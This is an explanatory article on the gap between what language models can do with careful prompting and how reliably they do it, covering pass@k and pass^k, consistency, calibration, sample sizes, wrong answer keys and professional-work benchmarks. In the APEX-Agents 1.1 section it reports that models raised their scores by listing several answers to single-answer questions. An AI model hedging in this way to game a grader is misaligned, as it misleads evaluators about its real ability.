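# Can AI Models Be Made to Do Reliably What They Now Do Only with Careful Prompting?

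## What is the difference between being able to do a task and doing it reliably?

A large language model is a program that has learned, from enormous amounts of text, to predict what text comes next. People now ask such models to write software, draft contracts and analyse accounts, and the results are uneven. A model may do a task badly after a brief request and well after a longer, more careful one. It may also succeed at a request and fail at the same one an hour later. Researchers therefore distinguish capability, what a model can do at its best, from reliability, how dependably it does it when someone simply asks. People have argued since at least the summer of 2020 about how far reliability can catch up with capability, and with what trade-offs.

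In the summer of 2020, OpenAI was letting a limited number of people try its new model, GPT-3. One of them, the software engineer Kevin Lacker, tested how close it came to passing for a person. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020), Lacker reported that it did well on questions about presidents and about how many eyes a giraffe has. But when asked how many eyes the sun has, it answered one, and when asked how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, it answered two. Lacker concluded that GPT-3 was not quite able to object that a question was nonsense.

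Each session had opened with a short text suggested by OpenAI, which contained five sensible questions with plain factual answers. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI replied on Twitter that this opening was causing the problem. Cammarata wrote a new one, which Arram Sabeti examined in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*. It described a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and responds to nonsense with "yo be real", and it included two examples of nonsense. With this opening, the same GPT-3 model rejected questions it had answered before.

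### The parts of an attempt

The *model* is the trained network, which stays fixed while people use it. The *prompt* is the text someone gives it to say what they want, including any opening like Cammarata's. Here, *focused prompting* means prompting that takes special effort, such as trying many wordings, adding examples, or spelling out steps that a competent person would take without being asked. It is one form of *elicitation*, which is any effort to get a model to show an ability it already has, whether through prompts, software or a little extra training.

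Lacker used GPT-3 through a web page that did little more than pass text in and out. Most serious work now puts the model inside a *harness*, software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A model in a harness that takes many steps towards a goal is an *agent*, and one attempt at a task, from request to finished result, is a *run*.

Two runs from the same prompt can differ because of how the software picks words. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, and at higher settings it sometimes takes less probable ones.

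Sabeti looked at these probabilities when GPT-3 was asked how many bonks are in a quoit. With Cammarata's prompt, the token "yo" had a probability of about 36%, and the runner-up, "A", had 17.5%. When Sabeti forced the runner-up, GPT-3 went on to state that a quoit has two bonks. So at temperature zero it would object every time, while if it sampled in proportion to the probabilities, only about 36 runs in 100 would begin with "yo". But a commenter in the discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* pointed out that if the most probable token is wrong, temperature zero gives the wrong answer on every run, even where drawing several answers and ranking them would nearly always find the right one. Getting the same outcome each time (*consistency*) is therefore only part of reliability.

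### Cherry-picked demonstrations

If a model succeeds at a task once in twenty runs on average, someone who tries twenty times has about a 64% chance of seeing at least one success, which they can then post. They could also vary the prompt or the task and keep whichever combination looked best. They can do all this without being dishonest, because people share what impresses them. But an audience that sees only the one success can't tell how many attempts failed.

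The same commenter complained that fans like to share good samples, that critics like to share bad ones even more, and that Lacker's post was the critics' favourite example. That is a little unfair to Lacker, who used OpenAI's default prompt to avoid being accused of cherry-picking. Cammarata told Sabeti that the successful prompt had not taken many tries and might have been lucky. Disclosures like these let an anecdote count as weak evidence. It is better to fix the number of runs in advance, as in *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*, which ran each of four similar prompts five times.

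A slogan among GPT-3's early users was that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. Sabeti likewise argued that a slightly different prompt may do much better, so a failure shows only that the prompt didn't work.

One correct answer doesn't show that a model knows how to do a task. A program that picked every token at random would, with enough luck, answer any question correctly, and nobody would credit it with knowledge. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds on the probability that a model solves a given problem within a fixed computing budget. Below a tiny value, ε, success is effectively impossible. Above a higher value, δ, the model solves the problem reliably. Between the two, results vary widely and a success may be a lucky guess. A cherry-picked success is good evidence that the probability is above ε, but hardly any evidence that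 it is above δ.

Failing at a task doesn't prove that a model is unable to do it. This principle is easy to abuse, because if no failure ever counts as evidence, the claim that a model can do something becomes impossible to refute. In practice, failures do add up. One bad answer to the first prompt someone tried means little, but a month of fruitless work by people who know the model well is decent evidence that the ability is missing.

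### What counts as an ability

Philosophers worked on a version of this problem long before language models. On the traditional "conditional" analysis, being able to do something means that you would do it if you tried. A recent adaptation to machine learning keeps the "if" but replaces trying with something an experimenter can test. It counts a model as able to do a kind of task if there are background conditions (a prompt, a temperature, surrounding software) under which outputs best explained as directed at the task reliably succeed across many instances of it. Producing such outputs can be called "trying" without assuming that the model wants anything.

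The word "reliably" rules out the random program. Because the model only has to succeed under "some set of conditions", failure on one bad prompt doesn't show that it lacks an ability, just as a proofreader who misses errors in a dark room can still proofread. The clause about direction rules out success by coincidence. A model that has memorised the answer key to an accountancy exam will pass, but that isn't evidence that it can do accounts.

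The test for direction is whether the output changes when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and stays the same when the change doesn't matter. If a model is really adding 41 and 16, replacing 41 with 42 should change its answer, but replacing "plus" with "and" should not.

Under the default prompt, GPT-3's answers look like the continuation of a quiz in which every question has an answer. Cammarata made this point at the time, saying that GPT-3 was not trying to be right but was continuing the conversation with what the AI in it would probably say. On the conditional account, then, we learn little from Lacker's results about whether GPT-3 could detect nonsense, because it was not trying to in the relevant sense.

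The evidence from the improved prompt is mixed. Sabeti added more examples and put 51 scoreable questions to GPT-3. It objected to 14 of the 15 nonsensical ones and accepted 29 of the 36 sensible ones. Partway through, it dismissed the question of how a computer hard drive works. Sabeti noticed that both examples beginning with "How" in the prompt were nonsense and added two sensible ones, after which GPT-3 accepted the question. The 29 includes this corrected answer.

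Sabeti then rewrote the prompt's own nonsense examples as sensible questions. The prompt had asked where rocks learn to play piano. When asked where people learn to play piano, GPT-3 answered "yo be real", and it gave the same answer when asked why Hawaii has so many rainbows. Asked *how* one learns the piano, it replied "Practice." GPT-3 did poorly on both halves of the test, because it still answered "yo be real" after the nonsense question became sensible, but changed its answer after a minor change from "where" to "how".

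The computer scientist Ernest Davis suspected that GPT-3 was mostly separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, rather than sense from nonsense. Davis (2022) allowed it three responses: the answer, "I don't know" for meaningful questions beyond its knowledge, and "yo be real" for pure nonsense. Davis published every question tried with that prompt. GPT-3 dismissed as nonsense the meaningful question of whether any Dutch landscape paintings are within a mile of a hot dog stand, and it answered "I don't know" when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Davis judged it better than chance on a very small sample, but "certainly not reliable". With help, GPT-3 could apparently tell glaring nonsense from everyday questions, but nobody had shown that it could tell nonsense from questions that were merely odd.

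Another objection is that the improved prompt helped the model by warning it that some questions would be nonsense. Such questions are rare in ordinary text, and the warning makes them much easier to spot, but a competent person wouldn't need it. One commenter on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* (2022) argued that GPT-3 was very capable of saying "I don't know" but, because of its training data, was unlikely to do so of its own accord. Another doubted this explanation, since people write "I don't know" on the internet all the time. Whatever the cause, under the conditional account the model has the ability regardless of how much help it needed to show it.

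The same question arises with newer models. Arena, which publishes comparisons of models, describes a 2026 test called BullshitBench, which consists of 100 nonsense questions that use real terminology from software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Across 88 model configurations, the share of answers that clearly rejected the question ranged from 2% to 91%. *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique* objects that the scoring heavily rewards flat refusal to engage, and so mixes the ability to detect nonsense with a style of response. This is a strong objection, because a low score might mean that a model cannot detect the flaw, or that it can but still produces an answer meant to help. Adding a sentence to the prompt might fix the second problem but would do little for the first.

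### Three senses of "feasible"

People who argue about whether careful prompting "works" are often defending different claims, and it helps to have names for them.

A task is feasible *in principle* if some prompt gets the model to do it. This is a low bar, because any question with a short answer has a prompt that contains the answer and tells the model to repeat it. Even if we exclude such prompts, knowing that a good prompt exists is not much help to someone who has to write one.

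A task is feasible *in practice* if someone can find a prompt that works without already knowing the answer, and with less effort than the task itself would take. Cammarata's opening easily meets both conditions, since it took only a few sentences and two examples, and writing it didn't require knowing in advance which questions would turn out to be nonsense. The repair to the hard-drive question is a more awkward case, because Sabeti had to know that the question was sensible. Anyone can see that, but suppose the task is to find the one clause in a ninety-page lease that contradicts another. A user who keeps rewording the prompt until the model names the right clause must already know which clause is right, and so doesn't need the model. The obvious remedy is to adjust the prompt on old leases whose faults are known and then use it on new ones, which is fine as long as the prompt still works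 on them.

A task is feasible *in general use* if the prompt keeps working across new tasks of the same kind, across wordings that mean the same thing, and in the hands of ordinary users. *Robustness* usually means keeping the success rate through changes that should not matter. The GPT-3 prompt does not meet this standard. It made mistakes on questions about pianos and rainbows, and the person who fixed it did so by reading token probabilities and looking for accidental patterns among the examples. Most people would have given up when it answered a question about hard drives with "yo be real".

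### Which number matters, and to whom

For someone worried about misuse, it is already alarming if a model can do a harmful task at all. An attacker who wants working malicious code can run a model a hundred times, discard ninety-nine failures and use the one success. So safety evaluators try to measure best-case ability, with strong elicitation and several attempts, and they worry most about missing something that a more determined person will find. This reasoning depends on the attacker recognising the success and on failures having few consequences. If a failed attempt alerts defenders, the success rate per attempt matters to the attacker too.

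Someone delegating work is usually in the opposite position. They get one result, often can't easily tell whether it is right, and suffer the consequences if it is wrong. In *New Paper: Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) distinguish augmentation, where a person reviews what the model produces, from automation, where the agent acts directly. A coding assistant that sometimes suggests a bad variable name is a nuisance, and they accept lower reliability from such tools because someone checks the output. For high-stakes, unattended work, they consider unpredictable failure a concern until accuracy reaches 99.9% to 99.999%. The reliability needed depends on whether anyone can easily check the result. A programmer with good automated tests can try five times and keep what passes, much as the attacker does.

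It is not always clear which of these readers a published score is meant for. In September 2026 the programmer Simon Willison relayed a score of 99.2% "within four attempts" for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what compiled programs do. If the attempts are independent, this best-case figure is compatible with a single-attempt success rate as low as about 70%. That rate would be frightening in a tool used by an attacker, but mediocre for an employee.

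A score also depends on the settings used in the test. Fortune (2026) found that month that OpenAI had published two scores for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on its internal version of a cybersecurity test called ExploitBench, first 5.5% and later 11.5%. OpenAI said that the higher score came from a reasoning level it does not sell, and that it was looking into restoring the lower one. A customer deciding what to buy should go by the lower score, but an evaluator asking what the model could do for someone with full access needs the higher one, and would probably also want to know whether an even more generous setting would raise the score further.

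## How is reliability measured when a task can be run many times?

A success rate means little unless the reader knows how many runs it is based on. Researchers mostly use three scores, which they calculate by giving an agent the same tasks several times and counting the successes.

### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Suppose an agent has probability p of succeeding at a task, and that one run has no effect on the next. The chance that k runs all succeed is p^k. The chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the chance that all k runs succeed, averaged over the tasks in a test, and pass@k is the same average for the chance of at least one success. When k is 1, both equal the average success rate, pass@1.

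As k grows, pass@k rises because only one run has to succeed, while pass^k falls because every run has to. If p is 50%, pass@k is 75% and pass^k is 25% for two runs. For eight runs, they are 99.6% and 0.4%. Both measures stay the same for tasks that the agent always or never solves. So with a very large k, pass@k approaches the share of tasks that the agent can ever solve, and pass^k approaches the share that it never fails.

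The best-case measure, pass@k, comes from tests of programming. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave it its usual form in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, crediting the idea to 2019 work by Kulal and colleagues. Chen's team tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, on 164 short problems with automated tests. It solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem, and an improved version solved 37.7%. With 100 samples per problem, the improved version produced at least one working program for 77.5%, but a user would still need a way to identify that program. When the team instead picked the sample with the highest average probability under the model, without running tests, the figure dropped to 44.5%.

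*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that a model succeeds in all k runs of the same task, because a customer calling an airline can't pick the best of a hundred conversations. In a retail task, a language model plays a customer who wants, say, to return a water bottle and exchange an office chair, and a program then compares the shop's database with the state it should be in. GPT-4o, then one of the best models, succeeded in about 61% of single runs on the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was only about 25%.

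Settings that help one of these scores can hurt the other. For one small model, Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and the best pass@100 at 0.8. A higher temperature makes sampling more random and the programs more varied, which is useful if only one of them has to work.

### Estimating the scores from recorded runs

Nobody knows p, so testers have to estimate these scores from a limited number of runs. If an agent ran a task n times and succeeded c times, the standard estimates for that task are:

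pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and n must be at least k. Testers calculate how often k of the recorded runs, picked at random, would all succeed, or how often they would all fail. They then average the results over tasks.

With 7 successes in 10 runs and k = 3, there are 120 ways to pick three runs, and 35 of them contain only successes, so pass^3 is 29%. The explainer *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025) uses the shortcut of cubing the observed success rate, which gives 34%.

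The shortcut overestimates pass^k on average. Suppose a task with a 50% success rate, and so a true pass^2 of 25%, is run twice. A quarter of the time both runs succeed and the shortcut gives 100%. Half the time one succeeds and it gives 25%. In the remaining quarter both fail and it gives 0%. The average is 37.5%. The standard estimate counts only the case where both succeed, so it averages the correct 25%. For pass@k, the equivalent shortcut underestimates the agent's performance. With 100 runs per task the difference almost disappears, but few people can afford 100 runs of a long task.

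The same explainer describes pass^3 as the chance of handling three rebooking requests in a row. That is right if the three requests are equally hard, but Yao and colleagues define pass^k for repeated attempts at the same task. An agent that always solves half its tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^3 of 50%. If three customers arrive with requests drawn at random from those tasks, it will satisfy all three only 12.5% of the time. A business that wants to know how often an agent will complete a day's work without a mistake should start from pass@1, not pass^k.

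### Always, sometimes and never

In *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) ran agents eight times on each of 480 tasks written by investment bankers, consultants and lawyers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 succeeded in 23.0% of single attempts (pass@1). It succeeded at least once in eight attempts on 40.0% of tasks (pass@8), and all eight times on 11.0% (pass^8). GPT-5.2 is no longer a leading model, but these measures are calculated the same way for any model.

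If GPT-5.2 had had a 23% chance of solving each task, its pass@8 would have been 1 − 0.77^8, or about 88%, and its pass^8 would have been 0.23^8, or less than one in 100,000. The real scores were 40% and 11%, which are much closer together because the tasks differ so much in difficulty. GPT-5.2 solved 11% of the tasks on every run, 29% on only some runs, and 60% on none.

The success rate in that last group follows from pass@1. The tasks it always solved contribute 11 of the 23 points, and the tasks it never solved contribute nothing. The remaining 12 points come from 29% of the tasks, so the success rate there was 12/29, or about 41%. The same calculation for three other models that Vidgen and colleagues tested gives:

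| Model | pass@1 | Never solved | Sometimes solved | Always solved | Success rate on "sometimes" tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 23.0% | 60.0% | 29.0% | 11.0% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | 63.3% | 23.3% | 13.4% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.4% | 66.0% | 25.2% | 8.8% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.4% | 62.7% | 30.8% | 6.5% | 39% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro have the same pass@1, but Gemini 3 Pro solved more tasks at least once, while Opus 4.5 had more tasks that it solved every time. Someone might therefore prefer Gemini 3 Pro if they can easily check results and Opus 4.5 otherwise, although a gap of two or three points is only about a dozen tasks.

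Elicitation has the best chance of improving reliability on the "sometimes" tasks, because the model has already produced acceptable results on them with the same prompt and tools, just not every time. If GPT-5.2 had done all of these tasks dependably, its pass@1 would have risen from 23% to 40% without its solving any new tasks. A better prompt might also help with some of the tasks it never solved, since failure under one prompt doesn't prove inability, but the recorded runs contain no evidence that it can do them.

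Eight runs can put a task in the wrong group. A task with a 5% success rate has a two-in-three chance of eight straight failures, and one with a 90% success rate has a 43% chance of eight straight successes. More runs would therefore move some tasks from "never" and "always" into "sometimes". A single grading mistake can do the same, which makes pass@8 and pass^8 more sensitive to such mistakes than pass@1.

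### Consistency without success

It is sometimes useful to separate how repeatable an agent is from how good it is. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, do this with a measure called outcome consistency. For a task with success rate p, it is:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

This formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, which is p(1 − p) and peaks at 0.25 when p is 50%. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². A task that the agent solves half the time scores 0, and one that it always solves, or even always fails, scores 1.

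An agent that always solves the same 60% of its tasks and an agent that has a 60% chance of solving each task both have a pass@1 of 60%, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second 0.04. The first is much easier to work with because its owner can learn which tasks to give it.

However, an agent can get a high consistency score by failing the same tasks every time. GPT-5.2's consistency on APEX-Agents must be at least 0.71 because 71% of the tasks had the same result on every run, but that includes the 60% it never solved. An agent that failed every run of every task would score a perfect 1. Small samples also inflate the score. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. With five runs, an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run scores 0.2 on average instead of 0, because five results can't split evenly between success and failure and are sometimes lopsided.

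They also measure whether an agent takes similar steps each time, which matters to an auditor, though someone who wants fresh ideas may prefer variety. They measure whether its costs are steady too. If identical requests use 1,000 tokens one day and 50,000 the next, budgeting is difficult even when every result is right.

Much professional work isn't simply right or wrong. In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) propose comparing every pair of outputs from repeated runs, giving each pair a similarity between 0 and 1, and averaging. Similarity can be measured by shared words or by having another model judge whether two memos mean the same thing. Like outcome consistency, the average doesn't measure whether the outputs are good, so six copies of a bad memo score 1. An agent that writes six good memos can also score lower if they take different approaches.

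### Robustness and knowing when to doubt

Running a task again under identical conditions doesn't show what happens when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness as a ratio:

robustness = success rate under changed conditions / success rate under the original conditions

The measure is capped at 1, so an agent gets no extra credit for doing better after the change. It is calculated separately for reworded prompts, for changes in the environment such as a new date format, and for injected faults such as a tool that times out.

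In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2025) replaced words with synonyms, reordered the requirements, and added irrelevant details and corrections partway through. The success rate of agents built on an older Google model fell from 96.9% to 88.1%. Dividing the second rate by the first gives a robustness of 0.91. There were only 20 tasks, so this result is better as an illustration than as an estimate. A fall from 10% to 9.1% would give the same ratio, so the original success rate should be reported with it. The ratio can also hide changes on individual tasks, because it stays at 1 if a rewording makes ten tasks fail and ten others succeed.

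An unreliable agent is much less of a problem if it can tell when it has probably failed. Rabanser and colleagues ask each agent how confident it is after it finishes a task. They then compare these confidence ratings with the actual results in two ways.

*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the success rate. The calculation groups runs by confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group. The score is 1 minus the average gap, weighted by group size. If a code reviewer is 90% confident about everything and right 55% of the time, its calibration is 0.65.

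*Discrimination* measures whether a model's confidence is higher when it succeeds than when it fails. It is the fraction of success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. Random confidence scores give about 0.5, and a score of 1 means every success had higher confidence than every failure.

An agent can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination, or the reverse. If it is 70% confident every time and succeeds 70% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help its owner find the 30% of runs that failed. If its confidence is 20% on failures and 30% on successes, those numbers are far too low, but its owner can use them to separate successes from failures perfectly. Discrimination matters more for deciding what to send to a human reviewer.

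The version of the *Brier score* that Rabanser and colleagues use combines the two. It is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. The agent that is always 70% confident scores 0.79. An agent with the same success rate that is 95% confident when right and 30% confident when wrong scores 0.97. Because these agents give their confidence after the work is done, the measures are more helpful for deciding which results to check than for deciding which jobs to hand over.

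### How many runs are enough?

Confirming high reliability takes a lot of runs. If an agent's true success rate is 99%, it has a 0.99^n chance of getting through n runs without a failure. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 99%, n has to be large enough to bring that chance below 5%. Jose (2023) gives the general rule, which is a standard one in industrial quality control:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

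Showing with 95% confidence that a model succeeds at a task at least 95% of the time takes 59 runs without a failure. At the same confidence level, showing 99% reliability takes 299 runs without a failure, or 473 runs if one fails. Showing 99.9% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and showing 99.999%, the top of the range that Rabanser and colleagues have in mind for high-stakes unattended work, takes about 300,000.

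Smaller tests support much weaker claims. According to a table in *Computation of Reliability Statistics for Success-Failure Experiments* (2023), a hundred runs without a failure support a reliability of at least 97.0% at 95% confidence, while ten support only 74.1%. By the same formula, eight successes in eight runs support only 69%, so an "always solved" task on APEX-Agents may not be reliable enough to run unattended.

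This arithmetic holds only if the runs are independent and resemble the work the agent will do. Three hundred successes on one task are little evidence that the agent will succeed at another. Failures also cluster, for instance when a tool goes down for an afternoon, and a test that misses the outage will overstate the agent's reliability. If the developer changes the prompt after a failure, the count has to start again.

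Comparing two agents is a different problem, because a difference in their average scores may be due to chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with automated tests. They combined three openly available models, two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on every task. Within a single combination, the best and worst of the ten overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A developer could therefore report an improvement of two or three points by running the same agent twice and publishing the better score.

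Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical runs, because tiny rounding differences, which depend on the hardware and on what else the server is processing, sometimes change which token is most probable. One model's scores still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% at temperature zero. When Bjarnason and colleagues switched another model from its recommended temperature to zero, its average score in one harness fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

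One pair of runs at temperature zero shows how a small difference grows. The task was to change a component of Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens of the two runs were identical, but then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first looked inside a single file and put the new code in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

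Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation, each agent needs about nine runs of the whole benchmark to give an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of two points. Detecting a one-point improvement takes 36 runs, while a ten-point difference usually shows up in one. The models they tested were well short of the best available, so these numbers may not carry over to stronger ones, but the same calculation works with any measured variation.

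Averages over hundreds of tasks are much steadier than results on individual tasks. If an agent tossed a coin on each of 500 tasks, its overall score would typically land within about two points of 50%, but no one could predict which tasks it would solve. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of the same agent with GPT-4, each of which solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of the tasks. Across the six runs, the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once, so the set of tasks it solved changed from run to run.

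Scores on a single long task can vary widely between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of work in business software, describes a task on which one model's score ranged from 0 to 0.679 over repeated runs, although the testers reset the software to the same state before each one. A customer who tried that task once could have concluded that the agent was useless, or that it could do most of the task.

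### Wrong answer keys

All of these calculations assume that the test marks answers correctly. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%, and nobody can tell from the score alone whether the missing 5% comes from errors by the model or errors in the key. This hardly matters for measuring progress from 30% to 60%, but it matters a great deal for measuring reliability, because the interesting differences are all in the last few percent.

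In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) looked for faulty questions and wrong answers in fifteen older benchmarks on which models already did well. They gave every question to several models and checked by hand each question where at least one model's answer didn't match the key. In a sample of 300 school mathematics problems from a benchmark called SVAMP, they threw out 27 as badly written and corrected the answers to three more. In one problem, someone has 14 bags of cookies and the question is how many bags there are, but the answer in the key was 2.

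Models made an average of 18.8 errors on the original SVAMP sample but 4.3 on the cleaned version, so faults in the test caused more than three quarters of their apparent errors. Their real error rate was about 1.6%, not 6%. But on a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, cleaning only reduced the average from 16.6 errors to 15.0. Researchers had tended to retire a benchmark once models reached 90% or 95% because they assumed the remaining errors were mostly faults in the test, which was roughly true of SVAMP but far from true of the pronoun puzzles.

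Some of the real failures followed a pattern. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided 4,422 students by 6 seats per bus to get 737 buses, then rounded up to 738 because "we can't have a fraction of a bus". It made this mistake on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. The study tested models from January 2025 and earlier, so its results show little about current ones. But such a mistake is easy to miss when most of the answers marked wrong are actually right.

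Vendrow and colleagues' method can't catch a question on which all the models agree with a wrong answer key, so their error counts are minimums. Tests of agents also contain errors. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. Accuracy and calibration were clearly better on the clean tasks. Calibration improved because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the key is wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve, which makes sense because an agent that fails a faulty task every time is perfectly consistent.

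Faulty answer keys are especially damaging to a test for very high reliability. Suppose a tester gives a perfect agent 299 different tasks and allows no failures, to show 99% reliability. If 1% of the keys are wrong, the agent has about a 5% chance of passing.

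## How well do current models do professional work?

In November 2026, the top score was 84% on one test of professional work and 12% on another. Both tests include finance and law, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was among the leaders on both. The tests differ in what the model has to find out for itself, what it has to produce, and how hard the makers tried to write tasks that models fail. Someone deciding what to delegate needs those details to make much use of either score.

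### Briefs that contain everything

OpenAI released GDPval, probably the most quoted of these tests, in September 2025. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks from 44 occupations. One task was to write a report for a chief of police about buying new duty rifles. The model was given a brief and any reference files, and produced work such as a document, a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Expert graders compared this with a professional's work, without knowing which was which, and rated it better, as good or worse. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to matching the professionals in nearly all the sectors tested.

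The newest scores come from *APEX Benchmarks*, a set of leaderboards run by Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to write tests and training data for AI. In mid-November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led on GDPval with 88.3%. That figure is a mean score, according to Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*, so it isn't the share of tasks on which Opus 5.5 matched a professional. A Google model, rather than human experts, grades the work, and Mercor leaves out seven tasks that involve video or archive files. The 2025 and 2026 results are therefore not on the same scale.

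The main criticism of GDPval is that it gives the model everything it needs at the start. Transformer observed that models did well when they were given the brief, the data and the formatting rules, and less well in occupations that depend on inferring what a client wants but hasn't said. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), who present a rival test in *GDPx*, call GDPval "woefully inadequate" for today's leading models because OpenAI designed it before agents were in common use. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, make a similar but milder criticism of GDPval and two other tests. They expect progress on such tests to correlate with real usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that a model could do a whole job.

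This criticism is fair, although plenty of real work does come with a good brief. Somebody had to write that brief and collect the files, which in many jobs is a substantial part of the work. A high GDPval score is stronger evidence of what a model can do after a professional has done this preparation than of what it can do with a two-line request from a manager.

### Looking for the missing information

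APEX-Agents is closer to the two-line request. To build it, Vidgen and colleagues formed teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers and gave them roles such as partner and analyst. Each team spent five to ten days on a realistic project, with one expert playing the client. The emails, spreadsheets and slide decks from each project became a "world" of about 166 files, and experts then wrote tasks for it. The agent can use mail, chat, spreadsheets and other office software, but it can't search the web.

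In one task, the agent has to calculate a company's price-earnings ratio from the share price implied by a valuation model and the earnings per share in its annual accounts. The request is two lines long and the answer is a single number, but the agent has to find the right files and the right figure in each. Experts who had not previously worked on the tasks took an average of 1.37 hours per task on a sample of 96.

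A run succeeds only if its result meets every criterion in the task's rubric, which has about four on average. Google's Gemini 3 Flash led in January 2026 with a pass@1 of 24.0%. It met 39.5% of the criteria on an average task, so many of its failures were partly right, which is some help only if a person will finish the job.

Mercor revised the test in September. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) explains that models had begun to raise their scores by giving several answers to questions with only one right answer. Under the old marking, a response earned credit if it included the right answer, even alongside wrong ones. The new version gives no credit for such hedging, and the instructions warn the model about this.

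Bennett and colleagues also cut the test from 480 tasks to 240, had experts check that each had a single clear answer, added missing information to the files and repaired some of the tools. On the new version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the best pass@1 in September, at 68.6%. The difference between this and January's 24% does not measure progress, because the changes to the test also affected scores. Clearer tasks and working tools raise scores and stricter marking lowers them, and Bennett and colleagues report that the overall effect was an increase.

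The old version better shows how much the models themselves improved. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, a page that predates the revision, lists top scores of 67.9% in law, 67.3% in consulting and 55.7% in banking. The page describes its main measure as the mean score, the average share of criteria met. If these are mean scores, they should be compared with January's best of 39.5%. That would still be a large improvement in eight months, although hedged answers may have contributed.

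By mid-November, Gemini 4 Carbon led the new version with 84.2%, ahead of another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, with 82.4% and Claude Fable 5.2 with 80.1%. The margin of error is between four and five points, so the order of these three could easily change. It's also unclear whether these figures are pass@1 or mean scores, because Mercor's methodology lists both for this test and its overview doesn't label them. If they are mean scores, part of the rise from 68.6% comes from a change of measure.

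The most useful result for someone delegating work is that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a pass^4 of 56.3%, or about 135 of the 240 tasks, the highest of any model in September. Mercor now bases its leaderboard on three runs per task, too few to estimate pass^4 for the newer models.

Models are still far from dependable on this sort of work. Fable 5.1's pass@1 is 68.6%, so someone who gave it five tasks picked at random would have only about a 15% chance of getting five correct results. Bennett and colleagues found that a model would sometimes search the messages and clear up a confusion in one run, then not search them at all in another run of the same task.

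The instructions told every model that useful information might be in the project's files and messages. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages in 93.1% of runs, but Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only about 15%. Bennett and colleagues estimate that searching raised pass@1, measured task by task, by 29.7% for Kimi K3 and 24.3% for Fable 5.1. Kimi K3 could evidently find and use the information, so much of its unreliability came from not searching.

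### Work that a client would accept

Most tasks in APEX-Agents end with a written message, but the Remote Labor Index, by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, requires finished products. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the makers collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed on the platform Upwork, including 3D models, architectural plans, animations, sound effects and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

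The model gets the client's brief and input files. Three human evaluators then compare its work with what the freelancer delivered. The model succeeds if a majority of them judge its work to be at least as good, so that a reasonable client would accept it. There is no partial credit, so an otherwise excellent one-minute advertisement that stops after forty seconds fails. In early tests, incomplete work of this kind was a factor in more than a third of failures.

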